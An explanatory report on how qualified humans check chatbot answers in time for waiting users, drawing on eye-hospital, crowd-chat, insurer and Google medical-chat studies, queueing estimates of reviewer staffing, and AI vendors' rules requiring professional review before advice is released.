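# Human verification of AI chat answers when the reader is waiting

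## The time a chat allows and the time a check takes

Human verification of AI chat answers means having a qualified person check a chatbot's answer, and correct it where necessary, so that the user can rely on it. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, reply within seconds, but some of their replies are wrong or leave out something important. A doctor or lawyer can often spot the fault, but they have other work, and they need time to read the answer and perhaps look something up. Most of the field evidence on this delay comes from health care.

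Between November 2023 and January 2024, an eye hospital in Bangalore tested a WhatsApp chatbot for people about to have cataract surgery and the attendants, mostly relatives, who look after them. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial and includes an interview with an attendant who had a question about eye drops. The patient needed one drop every two hours.

For a question like that one, the bot searched the hospital's own documents and replied in 11.8 seconds on average, with a question mark beside the answer to show that nobody had checked it. It also sent a copy to the operating doctor, who could tap "Yes" or "No". If the doctor hadn't responded after three hours, perhaps because they were in surgery with the phone off, the system sent the copy to a second doctor as well, a step called escalation. A "Yes" from either doctor changed the question mark to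 a green tick. Verification took 162.9 minutes on average across the trial, so an attendant who asked right after giving one drop would have seen the tick about 40 minutes after the next was due. The attendant who asked this question said that with a wait of more than two hours, "the purpose is defeated".

Verification here means that a qualified person judges whether an answer is correct and complete enough to rely on, and corrects it if it is not. That person is the reviewer, or the expert where the job needs professional knowledge. The eye-drop answer was late because of both availability delay and checking time. Availability delay is the time an answer waits before a reviewer begins to look at it. Checking time is the time the reviewer then spends reading, looking up evidence, deciding and writing any correction. A second doctor on duty shortens only the availability delay, whereas giving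 the doctor the right page of the hospital's guidelines along with the answer shortens only the checking time.

### What a check is for

Checking the eye-drop answer can protect people who ask later as well as the attendant who asked. At the Bangalore hospital, a senior surgeon received the experts' corrections in a spreadsheet at eight every evening and picked out those that applied to patients in general. The system added them to its documents at three in the morning. The next attendant with the same question then had a better chance of getting a correct answer from the start.

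A check can also produce data to improve the model. In *Real-time On-Demand Crowd-powered Entity Extraction*, Huang, Chen and Bigham (2017) paid online workers to pick details such as the destination city out of travellers' queries to a flight information system. The workers' answers were good enough to use immediately. The researchers also trained a neural network on these answers, and it did about as well as one trained on experts' labels.

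Only a check meant to protect the current user has to meet that user's deadline. Training data can arrive a month later without harming anyone, and corrections for future patients can be made overnight. A system can therefore check every answer carefully and still fail to help the person who asked, if the verdict comes after that person has acted.

The purposes can also compete for the same reviewers. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital ran the chatbot for another 24 weeks after the trial, with 318 patients and attendants. Doctors checked the medical answers, and patient coordinators checked the logistical ones, on topics such as schedules and insurance. The experts left 1.26 percent of the medical answers and 25.14 percent of the logistical ones unverified. Much of the gap came from a rush of repeated questions on the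 day before surgery. But Sachdeva and colleagues also noticed that experts tended to skip questions specific to one patient, because corrections to those answers could not go into the shared documents and so would not save them work later. One such question is "When do I need to come to the hospital?", which has a firm deadline.

### Before, during or after the answer appears

A check can come before the user sees an answer, during the conversation, or afterwards. In *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, a Wharton School white paper for executives, Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) list six ways to divide the work between a chatbot and a human operator. Their running example is an invented patient preparing for surgery, and they give no timings.

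| Workflow | Who answers the user | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operator | Chatbot, in periodic audits afterwards |
| 2 | Human operator | Chatbot, during the conversation |
| 3 | Human operator, choosing among options from the chatbot | The operator, before answering |
| 4 | Human operator, approving or editing one draft from the chatbot | The operator, before answering |
| 5 | Chatbot | Human operator, in real time, across several chats |
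| 6 | Chatbot | Management, in periodic audits afterwards |

In the first two workflows, a machine checks what people tell customers for mistakes, so there is no AI answer for a human to verify. In the third and fourth, the user is waiting for a person anyway, and the chatbot only shortens that person's work. For instance, a hospital might have the chatbot draft a patient's instructions for the day of surgery, then have a staff member read the draft, change a line and send it.

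The fifth workflow covers two arrangements with very different waits for the user. In the surgery example, an operator must approve each response before it appears in the chat. This is approval before release, and the user waits through all of the availability delay and the checking time. Meincke and Terwiesch also allow the operator to step in only when the chatbot cannot handle the conversation or a second chatbot raises an alarm. This is closer to live supervision, in which a person follows the conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. The user then gets an answer at once, and the reviewer has to catch a bad one before the user acts on it.

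Management uses audits under the sixth workflow to learn, after a delay, how good the answers have been. The audits can lead to better answers next month, but they come too late to help the patient who has already drunk coffee on the morning of the operation.

None of the six workflows fully describes the Bangalore chatbot. It showed the user a preliminary answer, labelled as unverified, and later sent them the expert's verdict. The check came after delivery, as in an audit, but its main purpose was to protect the person who had asked. The Wharton list sorts workflows by how they divide the labour, which is useful to executives, but for a waiting user it matters more whether the verdict reaches them in time, or at all. Meincke and Terwiesch add that an organisation can mix the workflows, keeping humans in charge of high-risk requests and leaving simple, frequent ones to the chatbot. This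 would let it focus reviewers' time on the requests where a late verdict would do the most harm.

### How long people wait in a chat

Coworkers who message each other leave about 24 seconds between turns, according to *The Character, Functions, and Styles of Instant Messaging in the Workplace* (2002) by Isaacs, Walendowski and colleagues. They logged 21,213 conversations among 437 users of Hubbub, an experimental messaging program, over 16 months. The average conversation had 17.2 turns and lasted 4 minutes 23 seconds. Two heavy users left gaps of 22 seconds, while two light users left gaps of 28 seconds.

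Huang and colleagues used those 24 seconds as their benchmark for human help inside a live chat. Their online workers needed 5 to 8 seconds to pick out a detail, well within that limit. Finding the workers took longer. The recruiting method Huang and colleagues proposed aimed to bring people in within 60 seconds, more than twice the benchmark, so even for a task this small, waiting for a worker could easily take longer than the task itself.

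The 24-second average is a less reliable benchmark than it appears. Isaacs and colleagues counted messages as one conversation only if no gap exceeded five minutes, so the average excludes slower replies. Among Hubbub's first users, 23.6 percent of the "conversations" were messages that got no reply within five minutes. People also did other things during the gaps, and in 85.7 percent of all conversations at least one of the two switched to another window. The average describes the pace of chat between human colleagues in 2000 and 2001, but the logs do not record how long they would have been willing to wait.

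Research since the 1960s on how fast computers should respond sets tighter limits. The usual thresholds are a tenth of a second for a response to feel immediate, one second to keep a train of thought going, and ten seconds before attention drifts. These thresholds come from systems where the user gives a command and knows what should happen next. A chatbot's answer is less predictable, and people can read meaning into a pause in a conversation.

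In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with an AI assistant and delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the thoughtfulness of the replies at 5.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds. The delay made no significant difference to how many prompts people sent or how much they trusted the information. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Some suspected a technical fault instead, mostly after the longest waits and when they had asked for advice.

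The ratings were all high and differed only slightly, and the participants were paid and had a task to finish in one sitting. Someone with a sore eye who could use a search engine instead may be less patient. Still, the result is evidence against a sudden loss of patience at ten seconds.

*Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception* (Lavnikevich, 2026) reviews several other recent studies, with mixed findings. Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people recordings of ChatGPT recommending travel destinations after 4 or 30 seconds, and they were happier with the faster version. In a second comparison, between 2 and 8 seconds, the advantage of speed disappeared when the recommendations were complex. Wang and Lo (2025) had people chat daily for five days with a companion bot that answered either at once or after 10 to 60 seconds. Adults aged 18 to 23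 were happier with instant replies, while those aged 56 to 81 felt more comfortable with the slow ones.

The longest wait in any of these experiments is a minute. That is long enough for many "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they reply, but not for research-style tools that may search and write for several minutes. Some people evidently accept that wait, since they use these tools, but none of these studies measures how many do or for which questions.

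It is also unclear whether users would be as patient with a human reviewer, though experiments by Efendić and colleagues (2020), also in Lavnikevich's review, give some reason to think they might be. People judged a slow prediction more accurate when it came from a human and less accurate when it came from an algorithm, apparently because they assumed that predicting is hard for people and easy for machines. Users may think a chatbot is broken if it goes silent for a minute, but they might not if they are told that a pharmacist is reading the answer. This is an extrapolation, and the experiments used written scenarios in which nobody actually waited.

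All of this concerns the wait for a first reply. How long a user can wait for a verdict on that reply depends on what they are going to do. In the eye drops example, the check could take up to two hours. A question about breakfast on the day of surgery needs a verdict before breakfast, while one about when to take up yoga again can probably wait a week. Some participants in the Bangalore trial said they were content to wait for busy doctors when their question wasn't urgent. A chat needs some response within seconds, or at most a minute or so, to keep going as a chat, but the verdict on that response may come minutes, hours or days later.

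Showing an answer early has its own risk, because people tend to believe it. Lavnikevich ran two small experiments, with 36 and 34 participants, in which a simulated AI answered factual questions after 0.4 or 6 seconds. The effect of the delay did not vary to a statistically significant degree with the complexity of the question. But participants believed 64.7 percent of the answers in the text version and 68.2 percent in the voice version, although they knew that half of the answers were wrong. Readers who have to act before the check finishes will quite often act on the unverified answer.

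### Where the minutes go

Several things have to happen between the moment a chatbot finishes an answer and the moment the user learns the verdict. They add up like this:

total delay = (notification + queue) + (reading + evidence lookup + decision + correction) + return

The first bracket is the availability delay, the time it takes for a message to reach the reviewer and for the reviewer to notice it and become free. The second bracket is the checking time. Reading covers both the question and the answer. Evidence lookup is the search for anything that would confirm or refute the answer, and it can be zero if the reviewer knows the subject well enough. Correction is also zero when the answer is right. Return is the delivery of the result to the user. Software does that almost instantly, but the user still has to see the result, and a few people in the Bangalore trial asked their question,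 put the phone away and looked again when they had time.

In the 24-week deployment, the bot answered in 9.27 seconds on average, and verification took 160.06 minutes. When an expert tapped "No", the correction followed 1.59 minutes later on average.

Those 160 minutes are elapsed time, not working time. The only estimate of working time comes from the earlier trial, where one doctor put the effort at "15-20 seconds" per question, at most about 0.2 percent of 160 minutes. If the answer needed a correction, the work took roughly two minutes, a little over 1 percent. Even then, about 99 percent of the elapsed time was availability delay.

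The 20-second figure is weak evidence because it is one doctor's guess, and that doctor was not impartial, having maintained the chatbot's documents and co-authored the study. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, at 200 seconds, the work would still make up only about 2 percent of the delay.

Other details also suggest that the experts' work did not account for much of the delay. If it had, answers they rejected should have taken clearly longer than answers they approved, but the averages in the deployment were 162.76 and 159.47 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. In the earlier trial, the experts' replies bunched between four and five in the afternoon, when surgery and outpatient clinics had mostly finished, and over lunch between one and two. One doctor kept mobile data off except during breaks. Another had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages, so a notification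 could arrive promptly and still go unseen.

Waits varied widely around the average of 160 minutes, with a standard deviation of 134.74 minutes. Sachdeva and colleagues report that 51.74 percent of the medical questions and 69 percent of the logistical ones were escalated, which happened only after three hours without a verdict. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the answers took longer than the average, and that many of the others probably came back quickly. That would make sense if an expert either had the phone in hand or was busy for half the day. A user could not tell in advance how long the wait would be. For someone with eye drops to give, a wait of perhaps five minutes or perhaps four hours is in some ways worse than a dependable two hours.

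The two kinds of delay are not fully independent, because a check that looks laborious may wait longer for someone to start or finish it. In the earlier trial, answers that needed edits took 191.3 minutes to verify and those that did not took 151.1, a statistically significant gap of 40 minutes. Writing the edits cannot explain the gap if the deployment's figure of 1.59 minutes, which covers only corrections that somebody wrote, is anywhere near typical. Perhaps the doctors glanced at a message, saw that it would take some thought, and left it for later. The larger deployment did not reproduce the gap, so it may be a fluke. But among the answers there that never got a full verdict, experts had marked 12.08 percent as wrong and never supplied the correction, despite reminders. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads and the effort of composing a reply were to blame.

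The long wait for an expert to become available should also occur outside this eye hospital, wherever experts check answers in the gaps of another job, such as surgery or teaching. The very short checking time is more specific to this hospital, which does more than 50 of these operations a day. Its doctors were answering questions about an operation they perform constantly, so they have nothing to look up when someone asks whether oily food is allowed afterwards.

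For a legal question, checking the answer can take longer than waiting for a reviewer, the reverse of the hospital case. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and the chatbot cites five court decisions. The reviewer has to confirm that each decision exists, read the relevant passage, and see whether a later ruling has overturned it. As an illustration, if this takes six minutes per decision, and reading the answer and writing a correction takes another five, the whole check takes 35 minutes. If a lawyer is free after three minutes, the tenant waits 38 minutes, and having the lawyer ready from the start would save only three of them. At the hospital, a doctor who was free at once could have approved a correct answer in about 20 seconds, less than the gap that colleagues leave between two messages.

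## Keeping reviewers on call during the chat

The most direct way to shorten the availability delay is to have reviewers ready when questions come in. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of how many reviewers to employ.

Suppose that, on average, a chatbot sends its reviewers 20 answers an hour and a check takes 3 minutes. For simplicity, suppose also that questions arrive at random and independently of one another, so one hour may bring 14 and the next 27. Checking times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, so about 63 percent of checks take less than the average and 5 percent take more than 9 minutes.

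One reviewer can't keep up with twenty 3-minute checks an hour. The checks take the full 60 minutes, so the reviewer can never make up the few minutes lost in each lull and falls further and further behind.

With more reviewers, the average wait before a check begins is

mean wait = C / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, λ is the number of questions an hour (20), μ is the number of checks one reviewer can finish in an hour (also 20), and C is the chance that all reviewers are busy when a new question arrives. The Erlang C formula gives C = 1/3 for two reviewers, so the mean wait is 1/3 divided by 20 hours, or one minute.

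| Reviewers | Questions that have to wait | Mean wait | Mean total with the check | Idle share of paid time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly all, in the long run | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Almost none |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 11 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes 8 seconds | 67% |
| 4 | 1 in 49 | 1 second | 3 minutes 1 second | 75% |

Adding a second reviewer reduces an unmanageable backlog to an average wait of one minute. A third cuts the wait by another 52 seconds and a fourth by only 7, while the employer pays for more and more idle time. No number of reviewers brings the mean total below the 3 minutes that the check itself takes. The one-minute wait is also only an average. With two reviewers, two thirds of the questions get attention at once, and the rest wait 3 minutes on average.

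Shortening each check reduces the wait more than adding reviewers does, because it cuts both the checking time and the queue. A single reviewer who needed only 90 seconds per check would give a mean total wait of 3 minutes, slightly shorter than with three reviewers who each need 3 minutes. This is why dividing a check among several people is attractive, if it can be done.

Real questions arrive less evenly than in the example. At the eye hospital in Bangalore, they clustered on the day before surgery. If questions average 20 an hour over the day but reach 40 an hour in the evening, two reviewers are as badly off that evening as one reviewer was in the example.

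### Paying people to wait

Researchers on crowdsourcing, in which people hand out small tasks to paid strangers online, have developed a way to keep workers available called the retainer model. A worker accepts a task in advance and earns a small wage for keeping a browser window open, but is free to do other jobs in the meantime. When the task arrives, a dialog box and a sound alert the worker, who usually returns within two or three seconds. In early experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, half a cent a minute, or $0.30 an hour, was enough to keep people on call.

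Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, worked out how large the pool of waiting workers should be. Each task takes one worker out of the pool, and the system immediately starts looking for a replacement. A task has to wait only if a burst of earlier tasks has emptied the pool. If ρ is the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement, then a pool of c workers will be empty for this share of tasks:

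P = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c / c!)

The reader's mean wait is P multiplied by the recruiting time. Paying reviewers to wait costs the retainer wage multiplied by the average number of people in the pool, which is c − ρ(1 − P).

On Mechanical Turk, a new worker arrived about every 6 seconds. If a task comes in every 12 seconds, the ratio of task arrivals to worker arrivals (ρ) is 0.5. A pool of two workers would then be empty for 7.7 percent of tasks and a pool of three for 1.3 percent, so an employer who wants to keep this under 5 percent needs three. Paying each worker half a cent per minute of waiting would cost about 75 cents an hour in total.

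An employer can also put a price on each late task and choose the pool size that minimizes the total cost. Bernstein and colleagues compare this to a pizza company that charges nothing if it delivers after thirty minutes. For verification, the price would vary enormously with the question, because a late verdict on a drug dose does far more harm than one on parking. A single pool size therefore suits both poorly.

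In the earlier experiments, 10 to 20 percent of workers on retainer never responded when called. The simple remedy is to alert a second worker if the first hasn't answered within some multiple of the usual response time. The Bangalore hospital also used escalation, but its limit was three hours rather than seconds.

The 2012 analysis also improves on the basic model in several ways. Workers can subscribe to a type of task and receive a notification when a place in the pool opens, so the pool refills faster. Employers can also share one pool. Bursts of demand at one employer tend to coincide with lulls at another, so the number of spare workers needs to grow only with the square root of the number of employers. If two services like the one in the example above, each with 20 questions an hour and two reviewers, shared their four reviewers, the mean wait would fall from one minute to about 16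 seconds.

Sharing workers is harder when not everyone can do every task. In one example from Bernstein and colleagues, assigning workers at random to any task they can do leaves one type of task with two and a half times as many workers as another. They propose a central system that assigns people to keep the worst-served task as well staffed as possible. A pool of medical reviewers would need something similar, since a dermatologist can cover some of a general practitioner's questions but probably not a cardiologist's.

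The most ambitious improvement is to call workers back shortly before a task is due. In a test of this, 50 workers played a game in which they clicked on a cartoon mole. After answering the alert, they looked at a "Loading..." screen for up to 20 seconds before the mole appeared. They typically moved the mouse towards it within half a second, compared with 1.36 seconds when the alert and the mole appeared at the same time. The length of the wait made almost no difference. The game was enjoyable, though, and people may lose attention sooner when the task is dull.

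A chatbot's operator can predict fairly well when the next check will be needed, because the user must type a question and the bot then takes several seconds to answer it. An alert at the first keystroke could bring a reviewer to the screen by the time there is something to read. This saves a second or so with a crowd worker, and might save more with a doctor who first has to finish a sentence in a patient's notes. Early alerts would also cause some false alarms when users delete their questions.

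### What happened in Chorus

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month of public use of Chorus, a chat assistant run by crowd workers. In May and June 2016, 59 people held 320 conversations with it through Google's messaging service. Several workers read each message, proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals. The user saw a reply only when 40 percent of the workers present supported it. Each reply therefore went through a small check during the chat, although the voters were laypeople with no special knowledge of the subject.

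Chorus, which needed no specialists, took 72 seconds on average to give a first reply. A quarter of conversations got one within 30 seconds and 88 percent within two minutes, but a few users waited more than five. An automatic message at the start warned users that the crowd might need a few minutes. The average wait was far shorter than an expert's three-hour absence, but three times the 24 seconds that colleagues leave between messages.

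The researchers could have had faster replies by keeping ten workers on retainer around the clock, but at their rate of $0.20 per half hour, this would have cost $115.20 a day, or about $3,500 a month. Chorus had about ten conversations a day, so the retainers alone would have cost roughly $11 per conversation. Instead, they advertised ten places whenever a conversation began and turned any places still empty when it ended into half-hour retainers. This brought the average cost to $5.05 per conversation, including bonuses and Amazon's fee. A later version cut the cost to $2.29, but the average first reply slowed to 110 seconds.

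Having too few workers weakened the checking as well as slowing replies. When only one or two workers had arrived, Chorus let them send replies without anyone else's approval, to avoid a long wait for more voters. This allowed bad workers to send deliberately useless or abusive replies. One user who asked how to back up a database received a link to a comedy video and then an insult. Huang and colleagues found only two such incidents, but a service that skips the check whenever reviewers are scarce will skip it most often in the busiest hours.

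Reviewers who check a conversation from beginning to end also have to wait for the user. Workers complained about long silences, and one asked "Are you there?" after two minutes. One user replied "Thanks" after 40 minutes, but the session had already timed out, so the system had to start a new one. If a reviewer leaves during a silence, whoever takes over has to read the earlier messages. Chorus kept a board of important facts to speed this up, but some workers filled it with junk.

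### Experts are not a crowd

The retainer model works so well on Mechanical Turk because an empty place fills in six seconds, and almost any worker can fill it. At 20 questions an hour, a pool of one worker would be empty for only about 3 percent of questions. With a single doctor and nobody else to recruit, the place stays empty until the doctor finishes a 3-minute check. Half of the questions would find the doctor busy, even if the service turned those questions away instead of queuing them. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an unlimited supply of workers, which is not true of experts.

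Paying reviewers to wait also costs more at professional rates. For example, suppose doctors cost $100 an hour, and the 20 answers that arrive each hour take one hour of work to check. The checking itself costs $5 per answer. Including waiting time, the cost is $10 per answer with two doctors on duty and $15 with three. The third doctor adds $5 per answer and saves the average user 52 seconds.

Doctors waste less time on call if they do other work while they wait, as crowd workers do. But the work has to be easy to interrupt, such as answering letters. A surgeon can't stop an eye operation to check a chat answer, so a hospital that relies on surgeons who are operating doesn't have reviewers on call.

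Licensing also limits the gains from sharing reviewers, because a doctor who can advise patients in one place may not be allowed to do so in another. In a Boston study described below, the clinic had to cancel one woman's video appointment because she was outside Massachusetts that day.

The same arithmetic applies to other professions, but longer checks require more reviewers and make readers wait longer. Checking the tenant's five court decisions took 35 minutes. At 20 such questions an hour, a service would need at least 12 lawyers to keep up, and the average tenant would still wait more than half an hour however many it hired. Keeping reviewers on call makes most sense where a check is short and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or where an organisation already has the experts on duty for another reason.

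### Doctors who were on duty anyway

The French health insurer Alan had such a group of experts. Since 2020, its customers have been able to message a doctor through its app from 7 a.m. to midnight. In 2024, Alan added Mo, an LLM-based assistant that answers patients under the supervision of the same doctors. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomised experiment with Mo.

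The experiment offered Mo to a random half of the patients whose questions fell within Mo's scope, and the other half formed the control group. Patients offered Mo could start with it or wait for a doctor. Those who chose Mo received its messages immediately, and a general practitioner assigned to the conversation had to rate each message from Mo within 15 minutes after it was sent. The doctor could stop Mo at any point, and it would not resume. The doctor could also hide a message, but then had to take over the chat. At the end, the doctor read the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm Mo's advice, add to it or answer remaining questions.

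In the control group, doctors wrote all the replies without AI, and the median reply took 4.8 minutes, including the time to notice the message, read it and type. At the Bangalore hospital, the average verdict took more than two and a half hours. The two services differ in many ways, but having doctors whose job at that moment is to answer messages must account for much of the gap. In the group that was offered Mo, the median reply took 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds. Patients also replied faster, in a median of 1.1 minutes instead of 2.8.

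Mo completed 298 conversations and sent 1,265 messages. The doctors rated 95 percent of the messages positively, rated 45 as poor, and hid 3. They found no inaccuracies in 95 percent of the conversations and a potentially dangerous inaccuracy in one. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

The doctors who gave these ratings operated the service and knew they were judging its AI. Five of the six authors worked for Alan and held stock options in it. Mo also handled a fairly easy set of conversations, because it had left to humans the 41 percent that were about insurance or paperwork or in which the patient showed signs of mental distress. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), on a Google system that withholds advice until a doctor approves it, likewise notes that Mo is optional and excludes high-risk conversations. It finds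 no agreed way of supervising such systems.

The 15-minute limit is long compared with the chat. Mo sent about four messages per conversation. If the patient took 1.1 minutes to reply each time and Mo took 12 seconds, the chat would last less than six minutes. A doctor could therefore meet every deadline and still rate the first message after Mo had sent the last one. The published results don't show how quickly the doctors usually rated messages, so some may well have followed along live. But under the rule, a patient could read a bad message, believe it and leave the chat before a doctor had looked at it. The safeguard would then be the doctor's closing message, which comes after the patient has read all the advice.

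### A doctor for every chat

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, tried much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, with 100 adults who had booked an urgent care appointment at the hospital's primary care practice. Each patient chatted with AMIE about their complaint up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked questions, suggested possible diagnoses and, if the patient wished, listed next steps to discuss with the doctor.

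A specialist in internal medicine watched every chat from start to finish. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the supervisor followed with camera and microphone off. Seven doctors did this job. They had instructions to interrupt the chat in any of these cases:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress in the patient related to the AI interaction
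- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient during the chat or just after it. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the supervisor stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors.

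This arrangement is close to ideal for the person in the chat, because the bot answers without waiting for anyone and a doctor is already there if something goes wrong. But it requires a doctor's undivided attention for the whole conversation. Supervisors also had to help patients log in and share their screens, and they described long sessions with older patients who typed slowly or took many medicines. They said they mostly just observed once a chat was under way. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive" and suggest it as a gold standard for safety oversight.

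Suppose an everyday service handles 20 patients an hour, each chatting for 20 minutes. Watching every chat individually would take 400 minutes of doctors' time per hour, or nearly seven doctors with no pause between patients. Checking one answer from each patient's chat, at 3 minutes per answer, would take 60 minutes. A doctor could supervise several chats at once, as in the Wharton list's fifth workflow, but a dangerous message may then appear in one window while the doctor is reading another.

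The Boston study also avoided the availability delay because patients had booked their chats in advance, so it did not measure how long someone would wait for a supervisor at nine in the evening. It did not test whether doctors could keep watching uneventful conversations all day, either. Seven doctors shared a hundred chats between April and November 2025, or about 14 each.

The absence of stops is encouraging, but with only 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent by the usual statistical standard. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Two people from the excluded groups still got through because they had told the clinic they wanted to discuss something else. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would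 recognise an emergency in a real patient, or whether a supervisor would step in quickly enough if it didn't. Participants also knew that a doctor was watching, and probably behaved better than they would have alone with a chatbot.

The study also had no comparison group, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) point out in Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger randomised study with the American health care provider Included Health, subject to ethics approval and meant to compare the AI with standard practice. Measuring what live supervision adds would require comparing supervised chats with unsupervised ones, or planting errors and counting how many the supervisors catch.

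### Stopping a chat and verifying an answer

Letting a conversation continue does not mean that the supervisor has confirmed the chatbot's answers. The criteria for stopping a conversation concern danger, and an answer can be wrong or incomplete without seeming dangerous.

In the Boston study, for example, AMIE's mistake about the date of the operation was plainly an error but no reason to end the chat. In 10 of the 98 cases that the researchers could follow up, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include the diagnosis doctors eventually reached. The supervisors weren't to blame for this, because the final diagnosis came from a review of the patient's records eight weeks later, sometimes with the help of laboratory tests or scans, and AMIE had presented its list as something to discuss with a doctor. But a patient would have been wrong to assume that the supervising doctor agreed with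 the list just because the doctor hadn't objected.

Three doctors who had not supervised the chat later read each transcript. They rated the accuracy of AMIE's medical explanations favourably in all 95 conversations where they could judge it, which makes it less likely that the supervisors let several serious errors pass. This review was much closer to verification than the live supervision was, but it happened after the chats had ended, when nobody was waiting.

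Mo's doctors rated every message, so they came closer to verification than the supervisors in Boston. But of the 48 messages they rated poor or hid, 45 stayed on the patient's screen. A poor message might be vague or badly suited to the patient without being dangerous, so leaving it up may have been reasonable if the doctor cleared up any misunderstanding at the end.

Live supervision doesn't make the check faster. Suppose the eye hospital's chatbot told an attendant to give the drops every four hours, when this patient needs them every two. The answer looks harmless, and a supervisor who knows the usual schedule but not this patient's prescription has to open the file. If that takes 3 minutes and the attendant replies as quickly as Mo's patients did, the bot will have answered twice more by then. The supervisor can pause the chat, which makes the attendant wait for the check, or let it continue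 and hope to correct the answer before anyone acts on it.

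## Holding back advice until an expert approves it

With approval before release, a reviewer reads each answer, corrects it if necessary and approves it before the user sees it. The reviewer can therefore stop a wrong answer that a supervisor following a live chat would see only when the user does, but the user has to wait longer.

While the expert reviews the answer, the chatbot withholds only what the user might act on, such as a diagnosis, a dose or advice to sue a landlord. It can still ask questions, give general information and explain what will happen next.

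### Rules that require approval first

Some AI companies already require businesses that build on their models to do something similar. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models has the strictest wording. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" Claude's personal medical, legal or financial advice before an individual receives it, and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, plus a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the advice. The business must also tell the individual that AI produced it. This version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks such terms. An older Anthropic policy also required professional review before delivery.

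Some answers in a conversation can go out at once while others have to wait for review. Anthropic exempts general information and explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given from review. A chatbot could therefore tell an attendant at the eye hospital what "every two hours" means on the doctor's prescription. If the attendant asked whether to skip a dose because the eye stings, the answer would have to wait for a reviewer because it would adjust a treatment. Similarly, a tenant could get an immediate explanation of the law on deposits, but advice on whether to take their landlord to court would have to wait.

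Anthropic also waives the review, where the law allows, for certain decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. A claimant could therefore learn of an approval in seconds but would have to wait for a human to review a denial.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibit tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI doesn't specify when the professional must be involved. A chatbot that gave medical advice immediately and sent a doctor's verdict an hour later might satisfy this wording but would break Anthropic's policy. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which concerns decisions more than advice, bars automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as health care and law, unless a human supervises them.

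These contract terms don't show how often anyone reviews the advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI's earlier wording as a way to shift liability to users. ChatGPT itself kept answering medical and legal questions under that wording, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* made clear after rumours that it would stop. So a clinic that builds a chatbot needs to involve a professional, while its patients can ask ChatGPT the same question and have an answer in seconds.

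In medicine, only licensed professionals may diagnose an individual or recommend treatment, but the rules on how much supervision they need vary by country and occupation. Some American states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) work independently within a defined scope, while others require them to collaborate with a doctor or work under a doctor's continuing direction. In some workplaces, a doctor must countersign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Elahe Vedadi and colleagues at Google extend this requirement to all the individual advice a medical chatbot gives.

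### Useful work during the wait

A reviewer needs facts before judging a case, and a chatbot can collect them while the user is still there. In the tenant's case, it might ask when the tenant moved out, what the lease says about cleaning and whether the landlord has listed any deductions. It could then repeat the facts so the tenant can correct them, explain in general terms how deposits work, and say that a lawyer will reply by noon tomorrow, without giving its own view on whether the landlord has to pay.

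This shortens the checking time, because the lawyer doesn't have to write back for a missing date and wait for the answer. It won't help much with reading five court decisions. The questioning can also use up some of the availability delay, if the service alerts a reviewer when the chat begins. Once the questions are over, the user then waits for

remaining wait = max(0, A − Q) + K

Here A is the time until a doctor is free, Q is the length of the questioning and K is the checking time. If a doctor will be free in 8 minutes and the questions take 10, the patient then waits only for the check. If the doctor is in surgery for three hours, the 10 minutes of questions barely shorten the wait.

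A promised reply time is only useful if the reviewers can keep it. Reviewers at the Bangalore hospital would have missed a three-hour promise for about half of the medical questions. Patients can plan around "by tomorrow morning", even though it sounds worse, and many replies would arrive early.

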